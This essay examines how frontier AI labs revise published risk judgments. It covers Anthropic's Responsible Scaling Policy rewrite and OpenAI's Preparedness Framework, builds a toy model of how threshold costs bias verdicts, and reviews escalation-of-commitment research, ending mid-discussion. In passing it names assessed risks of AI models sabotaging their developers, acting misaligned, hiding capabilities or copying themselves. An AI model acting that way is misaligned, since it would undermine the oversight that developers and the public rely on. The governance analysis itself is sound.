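# How frontier AI labs can revise their published risk judgments

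## What labs publish about risk, and what it means to revise it

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Several of them publish risk judgments, which are public statements about how dangerous their own models are. These cover whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, how likely it is to act against its developers, and whether the safeguards around it are good enough. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) published its judgment that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

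A judgment like that can determine whether a model goes on sale, how much the company spends on guarding it, and what obligations the company has to regulators. It rests on new and sometimes faulty tests of a technology that changes within months. Labs therefore keep learning things that bear on a published judgment, and each time they have to decide whether to revise it.

### The documents and who decides

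A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which dangers it watches for, what safeguards it will apply and who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, dates from September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. OpenAI's counterpart is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both companies wrote these rules for themselves, but the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. In the first RSP, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Its February 2026 rewrite made that promise partly dependent on what competitors do.

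Frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a lab says it will act or reassess. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The higher "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed in 2025 to halting further development at that level until it had specified those safeguards.

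When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's evaluations and safeguards. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in its November 9, 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, "though this assessment is uncertain".

A risk report is a broader, periodic document in which a lab assesses the risk from its models as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, and weighs the safeguards along with the capabilities. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated four dangers. It rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low". It rated the risk of help with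 known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and of help with novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty.

The last of the basic documents, the safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Labs have used the method more often than the term. An early example is the pilot report in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, argued that the company's models of summer 2025 carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published two reviews alongside it, one by its own staff and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The structure of such an argument is easier to see in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which numbers its claims from 1 to 8. Claim 1 is that the models are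 unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, so anyone who later finds evidence against Claim 1 can see which other claims need revising.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the RSP, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release, so these two people can change Anthropic's verdict on a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument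 that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers already create. The same two people propose changes to the RSP, but the board must approve those changes in consultation with the trust.

At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. It is now less clear who does the underlying assessment. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

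### A score, a verdict and a rule

When a lab publicly revises what it has said about risk, it may be changing a measurement, a judgment about a model, or the rule that defines what that judgment means. A hypothetical model, Heron, illustrates the differences.

The lab that makes Heron has set a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. It has promised not to put any model over this threshold on general sale unless it monitors every session. The lab tests models on forty simulated networks and treats twenty break-ins as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. In March Heron breaks into fourteen, and the lab announces that Heron has not crossed the threshold.

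In May an engineer discovers that a software fault had kept Heron from connecting to ten of the forty networks. With the fault repaired, Heron gets into eight of those ten, and its score rises to twenty-two. Only the measurement has been revised, since the model and the threshold are the same. The new score doesn't settle the verdict, because a score is only evidence for one. (OpenAI says that a determination also reflects "holistic judgment" on everything known.) The lab might keep its verdict of "not crossed" on the grounds that simulated networks have no human defenders. Something close to this happened in 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such omissions lower scores, but Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate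 to be low.

Suppose instead that the score was right. Heron broke into fourteen simulated networks, but after working with it for a month, security staff conclude that the simulations were harder than most real networks. The lab then announces that Heron has crossed the threshold, changing its judgment but not the score or the rule. OpenAI made this type of revision in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026, when it moved its model Astra from "might reach" to "meets" the Critical level for cybersecurity. Such judgments involve a lot of discretion. Anthropic conceded that ruling out the research threshold for Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". How large a risk is and whether a model has crossed a threshold are also separate judgments, and a lab can revise either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed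 with Anthropic that the risk was low but still found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

Third, the lab can rewrite the rule. It could change the threshold, so that only networks with a human security team on duty count as well defended. Or it could keep the threshold and change what crossing it requires, so that the company need only monitor a sample of sessions. Anthropic did the latter in October 2024 with its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Reaching that threshold had automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation, reasoning that these abilities did not warrant the stronger safeguards at the level first set.

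Outsiders easily mistake one of these for another, because most of them see only a line stating where the model stands. Suppose Heron's maker repairs the test in May, gets a score of twenty-two, redraws the threshold in June to require human defenders, and announces in July that Heron has not crossed it. The announcement matches the one from March word for word, so a reader would think the judgment had held steady, even though the score had passed the warning level and the threshold had then been changed. Readers can also make the opposite mistake. On November 10, 2026, one day after the date on the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it *had* met its threshold for research acceleration. Together, the two documents look like an overnight reversal. But the filing rested on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress,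 while the card concerned a single model, so both can be true, as Zinner argues. Redactions make it even harder for outsiders to tell which of the three has changed.

Confusing score corrections with threshold changes does some damage. Correcting a faulty score is ordinary good practice and shouldn't hurt a lab's reputation, but a lab that redraws a threshold just as a model approaches it should face hard questions. Labs will hesitate to correct their scores if the public treats every change as backsliding. But if the public accepts every change as good science, labs can change their rules for other reasons and claim they were responding to what they had learned.

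### Upward and downward

Any of these revisions can go toward more risk or toward less, and the direction does a lot to determine who objects.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also retroactively revised its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A blogger's reading of the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls that second change "quiet". Few people outside a company will protest when it announces that its product is riskier than it had thought. Resistance to an upward revision comes mostly from inside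 the lab, which then has to strengthen its safeguards, delay releases or lose customers. The lab may also have to admit that for months it ran a greater risk than it had told the public.

Outsiders discount a downward revision because it saves the lab money. It is also harder to prove than an upward one. A single successful break-in is enough to show that a model can break in, but repeated failures show only that nobody has yet got it to do so. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its written rules also lean towards caution. Reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working is enough to start a review. But if OpenAI wants to lower its safeguards because a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, it must first confirm that this has happened, find that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the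 overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. This seems right as long as a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary precaution. However, a lab that has been too cautious may prefer to leave the error uncorrected, because the correction would look to outsiders the same as giving way to commercial pressure.

### Lock-in, and the case for staying put

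Lock-in occurs when a published judgment persists because changing it would be difficult or damaging, although the evidence no longer supports it. Suppose Heron's maker repeats its "not crossed" judgment in July. This is not lock-in if a second round of sound tests again produced fourteen break-ins, because the evidence still supports the judgment. It is lock-in if the tests produced twenty-two break-ins and the lab's own staff have doubts, but the lab keeps the judgment because its sales team has already signed contracts. Lock-in can also keep a risk judgment too high, for example if a lab that fears bad headlines still classes a model as dangerous after good evidence has cleared it.

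One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the lab would reach the same verdict from today's evidence if it had published nothing before. If it would, the verdict is stable for good reason. This test works reasonably well in principle for measurements and judgments, though outsiders can rarely run it. It doesn't work for rules. A lab that promises to withhold a model above a certain threshold makes the promise precisely for the day when withholding it looks unattractive, and on that day a fresh look at the pros and cons may well favour release. If the lab could drop the promise whenever that happened, the promise would not constrain it, so a framework is meant to resist change to some degree.

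Mowshowitz wants labs to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, but he grants that no company would agree to strict rules that could never be relaxed. He would allow labs to relax their rules but set a much higher bar for doing so, above all when a pending event prompts the change. Labs most want to change their rules when such an event is near. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, just as Astra neared the Critical threshold. The timing looks suspicious, but it cannot show on its own whether the company was loosening its commitment or keeping it. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and the framework did not allow it to continue development past that point without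 first specifying the safeguards.

Revision is difficult because scores, verdicts and rules are linked. A score should change as soon as someone finds a fault in it, while a rule should be hard to change under pressure. A verdict should be as open to revision on new evidence as a score is, but the rule attaches burdensome consequences to it, and the firmer the rule, the more a lab stands to lose by reaching an unwelcome verdict. Labs may therefore judge less honestly under more binding frameworks, yet a framework that is too easy to revise can lose its force. How can a lab keep its published risk judgments open to correction without making its commitments easy to escape?

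## How costs tied to a threshold can bias the assessment

Anthropic originally promised to pause if it found that a model had crossed a high threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, which attached a heavy consequence to that finding. It dropped this rule in February 2026. The employee who led the rewrite said one reason was that the rule had put pressure on the company's own risk assessments. Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise.

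### What a finding would have cost

Version 1.0 of the policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. More capable models required higher levels. In bold type, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect. Scaling meant making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

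Anthropic also designed its tests to trigger while a model was still somewhat below the level of concern. Under the policy, if a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, training would stop while staff worked out whether the model really was close to the next level or the test had been too cautious. If the model was close, training would not resume until the safeguards existed. If the test had been too cautious, staff would write a better one, and training would resume once the board approved the change. The staff's judgment therefore determined whether the company could resume training without waiting for the safeguards.

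By version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025, Anthropic had named the thresholds where this problem would be most serious. A model would reach CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could speed up AI development so much that one year brought as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic expected either finding to require ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop even states from stealing a model, but had not yet worked out what that would involve.

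Anthropic also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Version 1.0 was stricter. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its requirements substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and it ruled out the argument that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

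### Karnofsky's testimony

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and by February he was pushing for a different one. When version 3.0 came out a year later, he published a long personal account of the reasons for the change.

Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years. He saw no plausible way to have state-proof protections ready by then, except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so tightly that the effect would be much the same. The people assessing the models therefore knew that finding a threshold had been crossed could do the company extreme damage, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. He described "distortive pressures"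 on risk assessment, meaning enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had actually made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

This testimony deserves some weight, though it isn't conclusive. Karnofsky had spent a year campaigning for the change, he works for the company, and one critic pointed out that his family stands to gain a great deal from its success. All of that gave him reasons to make the old policy look bad. But a company gains little when an employee says publicly that its risk assessments were under pressure to reach a certain conclusion. A second employee, Drake Thomas, similarly complained that the old approach had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes those remarks, along with much of the rest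 of the dispute, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Neither man pointed to a wrong verdict. Their accounts are good evidence that the pressure existed but poor evidence about whether anyone gave in to it, since people often don't notice when pressure sways their judgment. Pressure could have influenced verdicts as subjective as the one on Claude Opus 4.6, although crossing that research threshold would have triggered lighter requirements than a pause.

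Karnofsky has also come to think that there is a wide "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet convince anyone else that it is high. Supporters of the original policy had hoped instead that a lab would reach a threshold, gather clear evidence of danger, and use it to persuade other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky's example is biology, where Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months and a well-funded randomised trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic, which calls this the "zone of ambiguity", explains that its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, which rules out a strong argument for safety but is not a strong argument for danger. Better studies take so long that more powerful models are available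 before the results are in.

The old policy placed the pause at the near edge of this zone, because Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold once it could not show that the model was below it. Karnofsky expects that a lab that paused at that point would look deluded and alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the rewrite for GovAI, are less sure, and think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have prompted others to act. The policy never forced a pause, so neither view has been tested.

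### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 splits a single list of duties into two. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

The gap between the lists is widest for models that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that neither users backed by powerful states nor its own malicious employees could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is more modest. It will fund ambitious research on security, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and publish what it finds. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for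 plans like these. Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. It will publicly grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it.

The official justification is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

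An appendix to Anthropic's policy still contains some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a model that can automate research, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that the appendix omits the most likely situation, in which no one is clearly ahead and a strong competitor has worse safeguards. He presumes that Anthropic would then proceed. Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, including the refusal to commit alone.

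Anthropic promises candid reporting in place of the pause. Its risk reports are supposed to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make Anthropic's own contribution look small. If the company goes ahead partly because of that comparison, it must set out what it knows about its rivals' models and safeguards, the benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on reporting but worried about the loss of fixed thresholds. Without them, he said, danger might rise slowly with no single moment that sets off alarms, an effect he called "frog-boiling".

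### The charge of a broken promise

Critics first point to how Anthropic had presented the old commitment. The pause clause was in bold on the second page of the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally" and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. In Version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said it expected most changes to be incremental, such as a new safety level or a modified set of tests.

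Employees spoke in the same way. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, says that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied when his ship passed the Sirens. When someone complained publicly that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. After the policy was rewritten, Hubinger said he had meant only that it had stated the conditions, and had never claimed that they would not change. Mowshowitz finds Habryka's reading of the exchange more natural. Thomas thinks Habryka took the remark out of context, but accepts that such things did happen.

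Critics say people acted on these assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, told Anthropic's staff that the company had used the commitments to dismiss its critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to impose binding ones. Thomas conceded that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also wrote that much of the early text and many statements by employees, including his own, had made the commitments sound far more binding than they were, and that this was poor judgment and deserved criticism. He disagreed that the policy had been meant to hold off regulation, saying its supporters had hoped lawmakers would copy it. Karnofsky said there was probably some truth in the claims that people had relied on the commitments, but he was surprised at how few could say exactly who had promised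 them what and which decisions had depended on it.

Habryka's deeper objection is that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the conditions for a pause whenever it likes. He argues that the outcome depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because if they did not, they would rewrite the policy. Mowshowitz therefore reads the contents of the new version as statements of intent and objects whenever Anthropic's staff still call them commitments. He adds that the company alone decides whether its "strong argument" for safety is strong, so it can always produce one if it wants to badly enough.

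Defenders cite the escape clause as proof that the commitment had always been conditional. The clause weakens the charge for the period after October 2024, when it took its broad form, but it only loosely matches what Anthropic later did. The old footnote covered a rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy before that had happened, as it acknowledges in version 3.0, and the new policy allows it to reach a threshold first. Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift of baseline, in which Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not keep up, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

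Another criticism, from a commenter who writes as aysja, directly addresses Karnofsky's testimony. Aysja argued that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure abilities accurately when the result might force it to pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. On this view, "distortive pressures" are a reason to have someone outside the company do the measuring, but Anthropic removed the consequence instead. The argument seems right, but it requires an outside organisation that is able and willing to do the measuring, and Karnofsky says Anthropic was still looking for organisations with enough expertise and few enough ties to the company.

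The critics approve of parts of what Anthropic did. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that the company was right to abandon it. He would find it odd for Anthropic to stop building models just because it had once promised to. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance, when it could have quietly edited the policy just before a release. But both want the company to lose trust over the change, because the expectation of losing trust was the only thing that had made the promise binding.

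### What the defence can show

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself, but he denies that a unilateral pause was ever the aim. The early proposals he and METR wrote in 2023 included escape clauses in case incautious developers rushed ahead, and he says he always expected the first version to change a great deal. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had been consistent on this point, unlike many of his colleagues.

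Karnofsky responds to the complaint that Anthropic can revise its promises at any time by saying that this revision took a year of hard work. He wants it to be difficult to change good policies for bad reasons, but he thinks it is a mistake to make every policy hard to change for any reason. He also defends the timing, arguing that if Anthropic had kept the old rule until it applied and then invoked the escape clause, other companies would have learned that such rules last only until they become inconvenient.

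Karnofsky's best evidence is about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. He believes Anthropic's models now resist them much better in the areas of chemical and biological weapons than they would have without something very like the old RSP. Researchers gave priority to the classifier filters largely because the policy demanded them. The filters then had to run cheaply inside the company's products, customers complained about false alarms, some of them asked for exemptions, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same filters. All this required help from busy people in many departments who did not necessarily agree about what was dangerous. They cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership backed it. Karnofsky takes this as proof that a policy of this type can change what a company does, though he is not certain that the result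 was worth all the effort.

The record on security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal. Karnofsky worries that this focus drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. At the next level up, the pressure did not work at all. The goals were so far out of reach that teams could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He concludes that a public goal motivates work when it is ambitious but achievable.

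It is harder to say which part of the old policy motivated people. Karnofsky mostly credits publicity, because everyone knew about the goal and missing it would have been embarrassing. If he is right, the new Roadmap should work nearly as well. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations can frighten anyone as much as the prospect of having to stop. We cannot tell from the jailbreak defences who is right, because that goal was both public and a condition for releasing the models.

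GovAI's assessment falls between the two camps, though closer to Karnofsky's. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to like it more as they studied it. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when that wasn't true. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in exchange, which they prefer. The loss of the pause commitment troubled them less than it did others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

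They are still seriously worried that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own policies without being as transparent. Another worry is that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, so for now it will be "grading its own homework". They think it could have taken on more duties without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain level of ability. And if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, then by its own logic Anthropic should be lobbying for regulation harder than it is.

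### A model of the bar

A small model makes it easier to see what is at stake between the two sides. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose Heron's maker has to announce whether its hypothetical model has crossed the threshold. Let *p* be the probability, on the lab's own honest reading of the evidence, that it has. Four losses bear on the choice:

- *H* is the loss from missing a real crossing.
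- *F* is the loss from a false alarm, such as safeguards that get in the way of harmless work.
- *C* is what it costs the lab to declare a crossing, whether or not the declaration is true. Under a rule like Anthropic's old one, this would be the cost of the pause.
- *R* is the extra cost of contradicting an earlier statement of its own, a cost that psychologists have studied in experiments on public commitment.

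If the lab announces "not crossed", its expected loss is *pH*. If it declares a crossing, it pays *C* and *R* for certain, and with probability 1 − *p* it pays *F* as well. Declaring is the cheaper choice when *pH* is greater than *C* + *R* + (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*F* + *C* + *R*) / (*H* + *F*)

If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm (*H* = 10, *F* = 1) and there are no other costs, the lab declares a crossing once it thinks one is more than 9% likely. This is precautionary, similar in spirit to Anthropic's rule of treating a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. If declaring a crossing also costs the lab 4 (*C* = 4), the required probability rises to 45%. If the lab has already said publicly that Heron is below the threshold, and reversing that statement costs another 2 (*R* = 2), the required probability rises to 64%. Once *C*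 and *R* together reach 10, it is 100%, and no evidence can lead the lab to declare a crossing.

Costs can change a lab's verdict even if nobody lies about the evidence or misreads it. A lab that puts the probability at 30% declares a crossing when *C* and *R* are zero but announces "not crossed" when *C* is 4. Outsiders see only the announcement, so they can easily be misled. If the lab used the low bar, they can infer from "not crossed" that it thinks a crossing less than 9% likely, but a lab using the high bar may think a crossing more likely than not. A lab could remove much of this confusion by publishing its probability along with its verdict.

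In the model, the grey zone is awkward because a moderate cost decides the verdict when the evidence leaves *p* somewhere in the middle. The same cost changes nothing when *p* is 2% or 97%. If Karnofsky is right, labs will spend years in the grey zone.

The arithmetic leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make the problem worse. *H* falls mostly on other people, and a lab that counts only half of it, or 5, has a bar of 83% when *C* is 4. The model also treats *p* as fixed, but the people who estimate it choose which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and whether to attribute a worrying score to a dangerous model or an oversensitive test. Pressure can influence each of those choices, and Karnofsky's description fits a biased estimate of *p* at least as well as it fits a higher bar.

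Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Staff who disagree with a lab's verdict may resign or go public. If someone is likely to expose a missed crossing, and exposure would cost the lab 5 on top of the harm itself, the bar falls from 64% to 44%. *C* can even be negative if a lab wants to advertise how powerful its model is or how careful it is being, which biases the lab towards declaring a crossing too soon. A real lab can also wait for more evidence before it says anything, although waiting means choosing to carry on under the old verdict.

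Part of *C* may be a loss to the world. Anthropic believes that everyone would be less safe if it were not at the frontier. If that is true, it is a good reason not to pause, but it has no bearing on what Heron can do. Under the old policy, one announcement had to cover both what the model could do and whether the company should stop, so anyone who thought stopping would be a mistake had a motive to doubt the finding. Version 3.0 separates these questions, so Anthropic can now report that a model is dangerous and defend its decision to go ahead in the same document. Mowshowitz, who dislikes most of the rewrite, grants that reports are more likely to be honest when they don't block anything.

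Even so, *C* has not fallen to zero. If Anthropic has a clear lead and finds that a model could automate research, the appendix still requires it to hold back. The same finding can also require it to submit a heavily redacted risk report to outside review. A case that relies on comparison with rivals still needs approval from the board and the trust. These requirements are much less burdensome than an open-ended pause, but some of the temptation to reach a convenient answer now applies to new questions, such as whether the company is in the lead.

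Lowering *C* also weakens a lab's reason to have safeguards ready when a model reaches the threshold. A lab that is ready avoids *C* and loses little by declaring a crossing, so expecting a large *C* gives it a strong reason to prepare. Suppose that, before testing Heron, the lab thinks *p* is equally likely to turn out anywhere between 0 and 100%, and ignore *R*. If *C* is 4, having the safeguards ready is worth 2.9 to the lab, on the same scale as the other losses. Lowering *C* to 1 improves the bar for declaring a crossing from 45% to 18%, but it also reduces the value of being ready to 0.9. Raising *C* beyond 10 gives the lab no further reason to prepare, because an unprepared lab would never declare a crossing at that point.

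The incentive also depends on whether the lab can lower *C*. Anthropic could lower the cost of its biology threshold by building better filters, and it built them. If Karnofsky is right that no company could have security that could withstand state attackers within two years, then no amount of work would have lowered the cost of declaring CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, and the penalty could only bias the assessment. A fixed rule seems most defensible where the safeguards are hard but possible to build.

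Version 1.0 contained another way to lower *C*, preparing for a pause, which got little attention in the dispute. A company that has arranged its money, contracts and investors' expectations so that it can survive a pause has less to fear from an honest finding, even if it doesn't soften the rule. Version 2.2 still required procedures for pausing training and told staff to expect that a pause might happen. Mowshowitz regrets that version 3.0 dropped these preparations, because a company that has not prepared for a pause may never seriously consider one. Preparation would not have kept rivals from overtaking Anthropic, the cost its leaders stressed most.

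## How public commitment slows changes of mind

A lab that reverses a published judgment has to contradict itself, and *R* in the model of the bar is the penalty for doing so. Karnofsky's testimony provides little evidence about *R*, because the pressure he described came from what a finding would trigger. The evidence for *R* comes mostly from psychology and political science, where researchers have spent fifty years studying why people stick to decisions that have gone badly and how others treat people who change course. Some of the best-known results have replicated poorly.

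### Staying with one's own decision

In 1976 Barry Staw, who studied how organisations make decisions, asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company in decline. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, and the other half were told that someone else had already chosen. All the students then read how both divisions had done over the next five years. Staw varied at random whether the chosen division had done well or badly. Finally, the students divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

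Students who had picked a division themselves and seen it do badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The averages in the other three groups were between $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people spend more on a failure in the hope of proving that they were right originally. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

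Attempts to replicate Staw's result have mostly failed. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) tested only the condition in which Staw had found the effect, and found no escalation. Some personality types cut the failing division's money and others split the money about evenly. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found that its 365 participants invested more in the more promising projects instead of escalating. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

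The general finding that people persist with failing decisions may be better supported than Staw's experiment. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, call escalation robust and cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues. Sleesman and colleagues also concluded that researchers had neglected social causes, such as concern for one's reputation. These causes matter most for a published judgment. As an exception, Fox and Staw found in a 1979 experiment that decision makers were most likely to put more into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

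If Staw was right about personal responsibility, a lab should have someone other than the original author reconsider a judgment. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested this remedy in 2022, and a database of replications, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists their result as mixed. Dorison and colleagues also cite work by Olivola showing that people will honour someone else's sunk costs. Using a new reviewer is still a sensible precaution because it takes little effort, but the evidence is too weak for a lab to rely on it. It would also be hard to do thoroughly. Anthropic could give the tests to a new team every time, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still be ruling on a verdict they had approved.

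### Thinking before and after taking a stand

Staw's students did not have to defend their choices to anyone. Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's views or actions to others "accountability", and its effects depend heavily on when people do their thinking.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Participants rated each policy and wrote down their thoughts about it. Half wrote their thoughts first, and the other half committed to a rating first. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom they knew to be liberal or conservative or knew nothing about.

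Two trained scorers then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only one side of the death penalty debate scored 1, and someone torn between horror at the crime and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a participant had to explain how such considerations fit together. The averages were as follows.

| Expected audience | Wrote thoughts before taking a stand | Wrote thoughts after taking a stand |
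|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they had not yet taken a stand, because they tried to anticipate objections. If they had already taken one, it made their thinking simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right. Having already taken a stand made no real difference to people who thought they were anonymous, so commitment alone did not explain the effect. When people knew the audience's politics, those who wrote before giving their ratings moved them towards the views of the person they expected to meet.

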